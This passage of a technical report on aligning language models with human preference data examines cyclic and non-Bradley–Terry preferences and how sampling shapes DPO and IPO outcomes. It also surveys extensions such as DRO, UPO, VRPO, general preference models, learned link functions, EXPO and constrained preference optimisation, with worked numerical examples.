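Preference data usually combine many people's choices, and the combined preferences may not fit any single score even when each person's preferences fit a score of their own. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that consistent individual preferences can combine into a cycle. If a third of raters rank three responses y₁ > y₂ > y₃, a third rank them y₂ > y₃ > y₁, and a third rank them y₃ > y₁ > y₂, then two thirds prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁.

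Pooling raters who each have a consistent ranking cannot produce the stronger 0.7 cycle. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so their pooled probabilities add up to at most 2, but in the 0.7 cycle they add up to 2.1. The same limit holds for pools of Bradley–Terry raters, because each one behaves like someone who draws a ranking at random. A cycle this strong requires individual judgements that depend on which two responses are being compared, for instance because people judge one pair on accuracy and another on tone.

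Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle, and this happens under much weaker conditions. Suppose half the raters follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 8, 4 and 0, and the other half answer at random. The pooled log-odds are 1.05 for each neighbouring pair and 1.10 for the first response over the third. These are close to the values in the example with log-odds of 1, so careless answers alone can create curl.

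Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separated the error that pooling causes from the error of a limited model. They consider a reward model that first turns a prompt and response into features and then turns the features into a score. Responses with identical features must get the same score. Let p̄ be the pooled preference for a pair, and let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all the pairs that the features cannot tell apart. The excess loss is then exactly

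E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))].

The first term is a representation error, caused by distinctions that are not captured in the features. The second is an aggregation error, which comes from preferences that no single score can represent together, even though the features distinguish them.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the two-thirds cycle, giving the responses the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model given only the first feature cannot distinguish y₁ from y₃, and averaging turns every preference into 0.5. The representation error is then 0.038, and the aggregation error is zero. A model given both features has no representation error, but its best score has an aggregation error of 0.038, so the richer representation does not reduce the total loss.

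They also argue that a representation can be too rich. In experiments on synthetic preferences and on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, adding dimensions reduced the representation error but increased the aggregation error, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The preferences alone cannot explain that minimum. If a finer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, any score built on the coarse one can also be built on the fine one, so the best achievable loss cannot rise. Any increase must come from how the researchers fitted the scores or estimated the loss, or from finer representations that do not keep every coarser distinction.

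The same split applies to DPO, with the policy's implicit reward as the score. Dong and colleagues derive lower bounds from this split, one of which counts only triples in which the majority's choices form a cycle. Its aggregation term is therefore zero for the example with a consistent order, even though triangle-curl detects that example.

### How sampling chooses the compromise

In the three-response example, pair counts mattered because the policy class was limited. When preferences do not follow a Bradley–Terry model, pair counts matter even for a tabular policy. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampling distribution only if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one policy were optimal however developers sampled the responses. It would have to reproduce the preference between any two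 responses, because developers could sample almost entirely from those two. A single score would then fit every pair, as a Bradley–Terry model requires.

Their analysis assumes a tabular policy and pairs whose two responses are independent draws from a sampling distribution μ. Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, counting y against itself as one half. In this report's notation, where β is the reciprocal of theirs, the IPO optimum satisfies

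log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = w(y)/β + constant.

DPO has no such formula, but at its optimum each response's predicted average win rate equals w(y). This predicted rate rises with the response's implicit reward, so DPO's implicit rewards also rank responses by w(y). With a uniform reference, both methods give the highest probability to the response that does best against the sampled alternatives.

The response with the highest w can differ from the one that most raters prefer. Suppose raters choose y₁ over each of the others 55% of the time, and y₂ over y₃ 95% of the time. Under uniform sampling, w is 0.53 for y₁ and 0.63 for y₂, so both methods favour y₂, although a majority prefers y₁ to either alternative. The order changes only when y₃ makes up less than a ninth of the sampled responses. Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed sampling distribution prevents this failure in IPO in general.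 For any set of preferences with a majority favourite, some distribution puts that favourite first, but finding the distribution requires knowing something about the preferences beforehand.

Both methods keep the order when preferences are strongly transitive, that is, when the first of three responses is preferred to the last at least as strongly as the first is to the second and the second is to the last. The example with log-odds of 1 meets this condition. Preferences can therefore violate the Bradley–Terry model without damaging the ranking, and in such cases sampling changes only the sizes of the gaps. IPO's gaps depend on sampling even under a Bradley–Terry model. If three rewards are spaced log 4 apart, the gap between the log-ratios of the top two responses is 0.30/β when nearly all samples are the best response and 0.14/β when nearly all are the worst.

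When preferences form a cycle, the response DPO ranks highest depends on how often each response is sampled. In a cycle where y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 0.7, y₁ might make up 60% of samples and the others 20% each. If w is a response's average probability of beating a sampled response, counting a match against itself as 0.5, then w is 0.50 for y₁, 0.42 for y₂ and 0.58 for y₃. The value for y₃ is highest because y₃ usually beats y₁, the most common response. With a uniform reference policy, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of 0.32, 0.23 and 0.45 at β = 1, and gives y₃ a probability of 0.96 at β = 0.1.

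If developers then sample from the new policy, y₃ becomes common and the next round of training favours the response that beats it. Chen and colleagues showed that repeated training can circle in this way without settling. Suppose some samples come from the current policy, the rest are drawn uniformly, and the reference is fixed and uniform. For the 0.7 cycle at β = 0.1, their condition implies that DPO fails to settle once more than about 22% of samples come from the current policy, and IPO once more than about 87% do. Moving the reference towards the current policy after each round lowers both thresholds.

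Chen and colleagues also ran the updates for 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Oscillations grew when more sampling came from the current policy, when β was smaller, or when the reference followed the policy more closely. These runs applied the update formulas to four responses at a time and did not train a language model.

### How common violations are in human data

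There is little direct evidence on how much curl human preferences contain. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* leaves estimating triangle-curl to future work. Measuring it for one prompt requires three responses and many votes on each of the three pairs. With 100 independent votes per pair, the estimated curl of the 0.7 cycle would have a standard error of about 0.38, small enough to detect the curl. Many datasets, however, record only one vote per pair.

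Counting cycles among single votes is misleading, because Bradley–Terry raters produce them by chance. Raters who are indifferent among three responses produce a cycle in 25% of triples, and raters whose rewards are spaced log 4 apart do so in 7.5%. Curl affects how often cycles run in each direction. If votes are independent, the ratio between the frequencies of the two directions is e^curl. Under a Bradley–Terry model the curl is zero, so both directions are equally common. In the 0.7 cycle, 34.3% of triples would cycle in one direction and 2.7% in the other.

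Preferences inferred from a single score per response cannot form cycles, and some large datasets rely on such preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. The largest of its three sources is a discussion site, where a later comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. In HelpSteer, each response is also rated separately. To obtain cycles from it, Chen and colleagues picked a rating attribute at random for each pair, which produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Because this procedure creates the cycles, the counts do not show how often people's own choices form them.

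The way developers generate responses can also make data fit a Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that this happens whenever the winner and the loser are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The score is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). If developers take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, a single score fits the data exactly, whatever people would have preferred. That score measures how likely the strong model is to produce a response relative to the weak one. The paper also proves that any Bradley–Terry preferences could have arisen from two such distributions, so one cannot tell from a good fit whether the data reflect people's judgements or the developers' choice of models.

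Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For eight models related to LLaMA, one score per model explained 79.8% of the variation in winning margins, compared with 26.4% expected if the margins had random directions. A common order therefore accounts for much of the pattern. The other 20% includes sampling noise and differences between languages, and Bradley–Terry win margins are not exact differences of scores, so this remainder is not an estimate of curl. Averaging votes over many prompts could also hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt.

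*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) says, citing earlier work, that feedback from varied groups of people often contains cyclic patterns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) says cycles are more common among near ties, on subjective tasks and where groups of annotators disagree, but gives no rates. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which deals with AI judges, treats cycles mainly as measurement errors to filter out, but acknowledges that filtering could discard valid preferences where the cycles are genuine.

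Human votes also contain systematic errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They did not measure cycles, but the example with random answers shows that unreliable raters can create curl even when everyone else follows a Bradley–Terry model. Better data collection may therefore remove part of the curl in a dataset, but more votes of the same kind would not.

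## Other methods that learn something extra

AuxDPO learns one extra number for each response in the training data and discards it after training. Other methods learn a value for each prompt, a separate model of the raters, several numbers per response, or the curve that turns a reward gap into a preference probability. Most of these methods are meant to fix problems other than a limited policy class. The three-response example isolates the effect of a limited policy class, so it shows how each method handles it.

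In that example the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the reference is uniform, and the policy has a single parameter θ. Any positive θ lowers the average reward. At β = 1, DPO returns θ = −0.43 when all pairs are equally common and θ = 0.40 when the pair counts are 5, 5 and 50. The papers do not include this test, so the results below are calculated from their formulas.

### A value for each prompt

Comparisons are costly to collect, whereas users often rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed direct reward optimisation (DRO) for such data. Each record holds a prompt, one response and a numerical rating r. In DPO's derivation, a reward equals the implicit reward of the optimal policy π* plus a term β log Z(x), which Richemond and colleagues call V*(x). This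 term cancels in a comparison, but with a single rating there is nothing to cancel it. DRO therefore learns it with a second network, minimising the average of

½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

Richemond and colleagues proved that π* and V* are the only pair that minimises this loss, provided the data cover every response the reference can produce. Their proof, like DPO's, assumes that the policy can be any distribution.

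In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of log 4 and 0, a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal policy is (0.8, 0.2) and V* is log 2.5. Suppose both responses appear equally often in the ratings. If V is fixed at zero, the best-fitting policy is about (0.69, 0.31). If a generous rater then adds 1 to both ratings, the fit moves to (0.63, 0.37), although the difference between the ratings is unchanged. A learned V would rise by the same amount and leave the policy unchanged. In ordinary policy gradient training, subtracting a value from the reward only reduces noise. Here it also prevents bias, because the responses come from a fixed dataset, not the current policy.

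V is no longer needed when there are two rated responses to the same prompt. Richemond and colleagues show that the loss then depends only on the difference between the two ratings and the difference between the two implicit rewards. Replacing the rating difference with a preference label gives the IPO loss. Learning V therefore adds nothing to DPO on pairwise data.

V does not widen the policy class either. In the three-response example, it absorbs the policy's normalising constant, and DRO fits the ratings by least squares. With equal numbers of ratings for each response, DRO returns θ = −0.5, the same as AuxDPO. If the responses instead receive 55, 10 and 55 ratings, matching their proportions in the unbalanced comparisons, DRO returns θ = 0.14, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.96. The ratings are exact in both cases, so the harm again comes from how often each response appears.

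Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They compared it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), an earlier method for single ratings, which they say assumes the same normaliser for every prompt in a batch. A language model judge preferred DRO's answers to KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. However, DRO had the advantage of training on the numerical ratings, while KTO's training data showed only whether each rating was above the batch average.

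The main drawback of DRO is that it trains a second network for V, although only the policy is needed after training. In shorter runs, DRO with two networks won 76.6% of comparisons against the starting model, while a version in which the policy and V shared one network won 55.5%. A version with two networks but a single value for the whole batch won 72.1%, so the separate network mattered more than having a value for each prompt.

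Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, learn a value for each prompt for a different purpose. Their method, UPO, lets a developer add goals that the preference data may not contain, such as a suitable reading level. The developer supplies a known auxiliary reward R(x, y), and training adds the following term to an ordinary preference objective, both to be maximised:

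γ log π_θ(y|x) exp(α(R(x, y) − V(x))/β).

γ scales the whole term, and α sets how sharply the term favours high auxiliary rewards. V(x) estimates the typical auxiliary reward for the prompt, so responses with a higher reward get more weight. Changing V(x) multiplies the weights of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, so an error in V(x) changes how much the prompt counts but not which of its responses the term favours.

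A method called MODPO instead puts R inside the comparison loss, where V cancels but the difference in R remains. Badrinath and colleagues object that such a loss never pushes the model towards the rejected response. Even when the auxiliary reward strongly favours that response, the gradient only becomes small. UPO's extra term doesn't compare pairs, so it can raise the probability of a rejected response that scores well on the developer's goals.

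Badrinath and colleagues used KTO as UPO's preference objective and trained five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. Their auxiliary reward combined reading level with a classifier's safety scores. In GPT-4's evaluations, UPO's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses 32.3% of the time, compared with 22.4% for DPO and 20.2% for KTO. But the starting models scored 29.4%, so most of UPO's lead arose because DPO and KTO made the models worse. On the tenth of test prompts most prone to unsafe answers, the classifier scored UPO's answers as less safe than the chosen responses 28.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% for KTO. Because the same classifier supplied the training reward, this comparison tests whether UPO optimises its stated goal but is not an independent test of safety.

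UPO adds only a small output layer for V and about ten lines of code, and it needs no extra passes through the language model. It changes the policy's training target but not the set of possible policies.

### A second model of the raters

A DPO estimate varies between datasets because raters' choices vary and because each dataset contains a different sample of pairs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) to reduce the second kind of variation. Before training the policy, VRPO trains an auxiliary model p_η to predict which response a rater will choose. This model can be larger than the policy, and it need not give each response a single score.

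Let c be a comparison in the data, z the rater's choice and ℓ(c, z; θ) the usual loss. Let ℓ_η(c; θ) be the expected loss if the choice were drawn from p_η instead. VRPO minimises the average of

ℓ(c, z; θ) − ℓ_η(c; θ) + E[ℓ_η(c*; θ)],

where c* is a new pair of responses to the same prompt, drawn from the reference policy. If the original pairs also came from the reference policy, the last two terms have the same expectation and cancel on average, which leaves the usual loss. If p_η is correct, the first two terms cancel on average instead, and what remains is the loss on new pairs with correct preferences.

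The estimator is therefore consistent (it converges to the true parameters) if either the reference policy or p_η is correctly specified. Statisticians call this double robustness. The theorem also requires the main model to be correct, which means that the preferences must depend on reward differences in the assumed way and r* must be realisable.

The variance reduction, by contrast, appears only when the main model is misspecified. With a correct model, the expected gradient for every pair is zero at the solution, so it doesn't matter which pairs the dataset contains. With a misspecified model, the expected gradients differ between pairs and are zero only on average, so the estimate depends on which pairs are sampled. In the three-response example with pairs drawn from the reference, this sampling accounts for about 15% of the variance in DPO's estimate of θ. A perfect p_η could remove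 that part, which would cut the standard error by about 8%. VRPO cannot reduce the rest, which comes from the raters' inconsistency.

The full reduction in variance requires an accurate average over new pairs. Ye and colleagues approximate this average by sampling a pair of responses for each prompt. If training reused a single new pair for each prompt throughout, that pair would add as much variance as the second term removes. Using several pairs, or sampling new ones on each pass through the data, would avoid this.

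Ye and colleagues also proved that VRPO has the same limit as the method it modifies, assuming the reference policy is known and generated the pairs. In the example, that limit is θ = −0.43 for both VRPO and DPO. The two methods differ if the counts are 5, 5 and 50, which a uniform reference would not produce. With an exact p_η, the first two terms of the loss cancel and the third samples all pairs equally. VRPO would then return θ = −0.43 where DPO returns 0.40, and the average reward would be 1.17 instead of 0.895. VRPO therefore corrects the imbalance in the comparisons, but the policy class is still limited.

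On HH-RLHF, with GPT as the judge, VRPO's answers beat DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on how much randomness was used in generation. Against a more robust variant of DPO, VRPO won 53% to 64%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, it beat the starting model 93.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for DPO. VRPO used a hinge loss in these tests, but DPO with the same loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the loss does not explain the gain. The improvement was smaller on forum-post summaries, where the available reference model had been trained on different data from the comparisons.

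These gains are much larger than the 8% reduction in standard error in the three-response example, although a model with billions of parameters could have far more variance to remove. The auxiliary model may also have helped by smoothing out unreliable labels, an effect the theory does not isolate. Developers have to train that model, sample extra responses and process them during policy training, but they can discard the model afterwards.

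### Several numbers per response

For the real-data experiments, Ye and colleagues used an auxiliary model that can represent cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced it as the general preference model. It replaces a response's single score with a list of numbers. In the smallest version, y has two numbers (a, b) and y′ has (a′, b′), and the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′ are

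s(y, y′) = ab′ − ba′.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a − a′, which is a Bradley–Terry model with reward a.

Two numbers are enough for the 0.7 cycle from the previous section, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁. Place the three responses at equal angles around a circle:

| Response | a | b |
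|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.99 | 0 |
| y₂ | −0.49 | 0.86 |
| y₃ | −0.49 | −0.86 |

For y₁ against y₂, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49), or about 0.85, which is the log-odds of a 70% preference. The other two comparisons in the cycle give the same value.

Two numbers per response can represent any preferences among three responses, so the model can handle triangle-curl. More responses can require more numbers. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2K numbers per response are always enough for K responses, by adding together several copies of the two-number formula. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* writes the model with a general matrix instead of these copies.

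A network could also represent cycles by reading two responses together and predicting the winner. But comparing all pairs among ten responses would take 45 passes, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first. The general preference model processes each response once, and its predictions don't depend on their order.

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on four cyclic datasets they built from UltraFeedback. The general preference model was 100% accurate on all four, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. A single score per response can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model's maximum accuracy on a balanced cycle is 67%. Three of its four results are close to that ceiling, although Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as random guessing.

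On the RewardBench benchmark, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures use the best of four list lengths for each network. RewardBench compares one chosen response with one rejected response per prompt, so it cannot show whether representing cycles caused the gain.

A policy must still give each response a single probability. Zhang and colleagues train it to achieve a high average score against an opponent, with the usual KL penalty. If the opponent is a fixed policy μ, each response's average score s(y, μ) is a single number that serves as its reward. In the 0.7 cycle with a uniform opponent, all three averages are zero, so a uniform reference policy would not change, even though the preference model represents the cycle exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore update the opponent as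 the policy changes. Their convergence theorem assumes that the policy class can express the solution at each step.

This approach works well on the three-response example for a different reason. The preferences contain no cycle, and the average score against the uniform reference is the true reward minus 1. Maximising the penalised score is therefore the same as exact RLHF, which gives θ ≈ −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. The benefit comes from learning preferences separately and then optimising the policy, so an accurate Bradley–Terry reward model would do equally well.

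The evidence that general preference models produce better policies is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with two optimisation methods and two sizes of preference model. After three rounds, policies trained with the general preference model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with the Bradley–Terry model in all four settings, but they also gave longer answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, their win rates were lower in all four. In one setting, the raw win rate was 48.3%, compared with 44.2% for Bradley–Terry, but the corrected rate was 37.7%, compared with 42.2%. Training takes similar resources to two-stage RLHF, because developers need a separate model and must generate new responses. The finished policy does not need the preference model, though a developer could keep it to choose among several answers.

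### A learned link from reward gap to preference

The function that converts a reward gap into a preference probability is called the link. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function σ. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, instead assumes only that some unknown increasing function Ψ does the conversion:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = Ψ(log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

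Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the preference only through one number. Kallus proved that the formula holds for the optimal policy whenever preferences depend on reward gaps through some fixed link. If the policy class contains that policy, the model is correctly specified even if the link is unknown.

A learned link can represent some preferences that have curl. When half the raters follow a Bradley–Terry model and the other half answer at random, as in the previous section's example, the link 0.25 + 0.5σ(t), where t is the reward gap, fits their combined preferences exactly. The same link has to apply to every prompt and pair, so the fit would fail if raters were more careless about long answers than short ones. A learned link also cannot represent a cycle, because a preference above one half requires a positive gap, and three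 gaps around a cycle cannot all be positive.

Kallus proposes three ways to train the policy. Profiled SPO (PSPO) alternates between improving the policy and fitting the best increasing link to its current reward gaps. Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) estimates the link by averaging the choices made at similar gaps, in a way that makes small errors in the link nearly harmless. Ranking SPO (RSPO) does not estimate a link. It asks whether the policy's reward gaps put the comparisons in the right order. In practice it uses a variant of the DPO loss,

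Σ log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)),

where s_i is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's in comparison i, and the sum runs over all pairs of comparisons. DPO would use log(1 + exp(−s_i)) for each comparison alone. Because this practical version still uses a logistic function, the theorem for exact ranking does not cover it.

In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the link from logistic to one that is almost flat near zero. A reward gap of 0.5 gave a preference of 88% at the logistic end and 51% at the other. All the methods did well with the logistic link. As the link changed, DPO's average reward fell, while PSPO's stayed roughly level and OSPO's remained the highest. RSPO's reward held steady under small changes but also fell under large ones. A test on Qwen3 0.6B, with only four repetitions, gave a similar pattern, and RSPO was the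 most stable of the three.

These methods still need an adequate policy class. Kallus says that the theorems do not cover a class that lacks the optimal policy, and that a method could then select a policy that fits the choices well but earns less reward. The three-response example is such a case. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, the best increasing link gives a loss of 0.65 per comparison for positive θ and 0.68 for negative θ, so PSPO moves the policy in the wrong direction, although it moves the policy in the right direction when the counts are equal.

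The comparisons cannot determine the size of θ, because an unknown link can absorb any rescaling of the reward gaps. The developer has to set a limit on the KL divergence and rescale the trained policy to meet it:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−a) π_θ(y|x)^a.

The number a sets how far the policy moves from the reference. In the three-response example, this rescaling multiplies θ by a, so the policy stays in its class, but a transformer's policy class may not contain the rescaled policy. Kallus suggests combining the two models' token scores in proportions 1 − a and a as they generate each token, which approximates the formula when the policies are similar. The link takes little computation to learn and is not needed after training, but this procedure requires running both models for every answer. Developers can avoid that by considering only policies that meet the KL limit during training.

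### Which additions widen the policy class

Of these methods, only the learned link can produce a policy outside the original class, and it can do so only through the final rescaling. Rescaling changes how far the policy moves but not the direction set by training, so it cannot add adjustments that a limited class lacks. VRPO reduces sampling error within the class, and DRO allows training on single ratings within it. UPO and the general preference model change what the policy optimises.

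| Method | Learned beside the policy | What it can newly represent | Needed at use | Main extra cost | Policies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuxDPO | A number for each training response | Rewards outside the policy class, during training | No | Gradients of the reference policy | Same |
| DRO | A value for each prompt | Single ratings, but nothing new for pairs | No | A second network | Same |
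| UPO | A value for each prompt | Goals the developer specifies | No | A small output layer | Same |
| VRPO | A preference model | Whatever that model can express, during training | No | A second model and sampled pairs | Same |
| General preference model | Several numbers per response | Cycles | No, but it can rank answers | A second model and policy optimisation | Same |
| Learned link | An increasing function | Non-logistic choices with a consistent order | Reference model, if scores are combined | Running two models, if scores are combined | Wider, through rescaling only |

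## Methods that change the objective instead

Most of the methods above keep DPO's identity between policy and reward and learn something in addition to it. Other methods change the identity or use reward information from outside the preference comparisons. Several address real weaknesses of DPO, but few help when the policy class is too small.

### Training constraints and the derivation

DPO's derivation relies on the exact optimum over all policies, which no training run computes. In practice, early stopping and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters towards zero, limit how far the policy can move. A 2024 workshop paper, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argued that the identity between policy and reward "no longer holds" under such constraints. The published version, *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct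 Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), claims only that constraints may obscure the link to RLHF. Both versions rederive DPO's loss from a Gaussian estimation problem, so that its justification still holds under the constraints.

The problem is clearest when each pair has a single label, as in many datasets. The best reward gap is then infinite, as it is when raters are unanimous. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the minimiser in this case is the same for every reference policy and every β. The policy a run returns depends on when training stops. With plain gradient descent, the first step widens the gap in proportion to β, so a run stopped early can end further from the reference when β is larger, even though a stronger penalty should keep it closer. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this effect by rescaling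 the gradient.

A limit on how far the policy can move acts like a smaller policy class. Shi and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF still agree in a small class if the reward model is limited in the same way. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) contains a similar theorem for constrained sets of policies.

The DPO loss can also be derived from more than one objective. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives it from an objective that applies the KL penalty only to the responses in the dataset. Under that objective's optimal policy, both responses in a pair tend to become less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The paper proposes extra constraints to control this.

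### Explicit preference optimisation

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out two properties that a preference loss should have and proposed a first loss that has them. Explicit preference optimisation (EXPO) is the successor. Its target is the policy whose own probabilities reproduce the raters' choices:

P*(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = π_BT(y₁|x)/(π_BT(y₁|x) + π_BT(y₂|x)).

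If the raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, π_BT(y|x) is proportional to exp(r*(x, y)), with no reference policy in the formula. One version of EXPO minimises

E[log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x))] − λ E_ref[log π_θ(y|x)].

The first term fits the comparisons. The second is ordinary supervised training on responses sampled from the reference, and λ sets its weight. The other version is a regression. Write p_θ for π_θ(y_w|x)/(π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) and p_ref for the same ratio under the reference. The loss is the average of

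(p_θ − λ p_ref − (1 − λ))²,

where λ now lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over many raters, this is lowest when p_θ = λ p_ref + (1 − λ)P*, a weighted average of the reference's preference and the raters'.

EXPO still has an implicit reward, despite its name. Its first term is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the reference policy removed, so the implicit reward is log π_θ instead of β log(π_θ/π_ref). Unlike in DPO, the reference policy appears in a separate term.

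This separation gives EXPO both properties, preservation and interpolation. Preservation means that EXPO keeps the reference policy at prompts where it already equals π_BT while improving the policy at other prompts. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO and a broad family of related losses cannot do this. Interpolation means that EXPO's solution moves from the reference to π_BT as λ falls, whereas DPO's solution collapses onto the single best response as β falls.

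Whether DPO's behaviour is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Suppose π_BT gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference policy gives them the same probabilities. At β = 1, DPO returns about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). This departs from the raters' proportions but raises the average reward by 0.21, as the RLHF objective is designed to do. Developers may prefer EXPO if they want varied answers, but not if they want the best one.

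π_BT is also a less natural target for a language model than for three responses. Suppose a good twenty-token answer has a reward 20 higher than that of random text. π_BT then makes it about 500 million times as likely as any one random string, but there are some 10⁹⁴ strings, so π_BT would produce almost nothing but random text. Real comparisons contain no such text, and the reference term and the starting point keep it unlikely. But EXPO then depends on the reference for more than a preference about style.

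In a test with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a tabular policy and λ = 10⁻⁵, EXPO converged to the target, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on one response. Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on IMDb film reviews, where both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. These tests do not isolate the effects of the two properties. EXPO may also have done better because its loss has a finite minimum even with one label per pair. If the reference gives the winner 0.1 and the loser 0.9, the first version with λ = 1 and the second with λ = 0.5 both stop when the winner's probability reaches 0.55. However, IPO also has a finite minimum and did worse.

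EXPO takes about as much compute as DPO. Neither version of EXPO samples from the policy during training. The first needs a set of reference responses, which require no labels, and the second needs the reference model's probabilities for the training pairs, as DPO does.

### When the reference favours the rejected response

The second group of methods starts from pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. Rearranged, the reward-gap formula from DPO's derivation gives the log-odds of the RLHF optimum for any pair:

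log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l))/β.

If the reference strongly favours y_l, the right-hand side can be negative even though y_w has the higher reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proves that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the data.

In a small test of the "only if", RLHF and DPO agree even though the condition fails. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, raters choose the preferred response 70% of the time, and β = 1. The reward gap is log(7/3), or 0.85, and the reference's log-odds are −2.20, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum multiplies the reference's odds of 1/9 by 7/3, which gives the preferred response a probability of 0.21. DPO with unlimited comparisons also gives it 0.21, because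 at that probability the implicit reward gap is log(7/3) and the predicted preference rate is 70%.

The published proof wrongly puts DPO past the RLHF optimum because it counts only the comparisons that the preferred response wins. Making that response more likely always lowers the loss on those comparisons, but it raises the loss on the other 30%, which stops DPO at 0.21. The proof also never uses the failed condition, so if it were valid, it would also show that DPO and RLHF differ when the reference is neutral, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

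When each pair has a single label, no opposing label counteracts the preference and DPO goes past the optimum, but this happens for every pair, whether or not the reference ranks it correctly. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds regardless of the sign, and that RLHF also returns a policy favouring y_l in these cases.

A policy class with two free probabilities contains every possible answer here, and DPO finds the one that scores highest under the objective. A developer who thinks 0.21 is too low therefore disagrees with the objective, and could reduce β. The preferred response's probability exceeds one half once β is below 0.39, and reaches 0.998 at β = 0.1. But β applies to every pair. At β = 0.39, the preferred response in a pair with the same preference and a neutral reference already has a probability of 0.9. This is the best argument for a correction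 that varies from pair to pair.

How often the correction would matter is less certain. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that 45.5% of pairs fail for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The average reward term is 0.20, which at that β means an average reward gap of 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would then pick the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the reward model's scores are probably on a different scale. Even so, roughly 39% of pairs would still fail if every pair had a 70% preference and the reference's log-odds were normally distributed with the reported spread.

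Differences in length could explain much of that spread. A good policy can give a detailed answer a lower total probability than a curt one and still produce detailed answers most of the time, because so many detailed answers are possible. A negative sign for one pair is therefore weak evidence that the policy behaves badly.

### Adding a margin or clipping the reference

The paper's remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for ranking the training pairs correctly to the RLHF objective. This leads to the loss

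−log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

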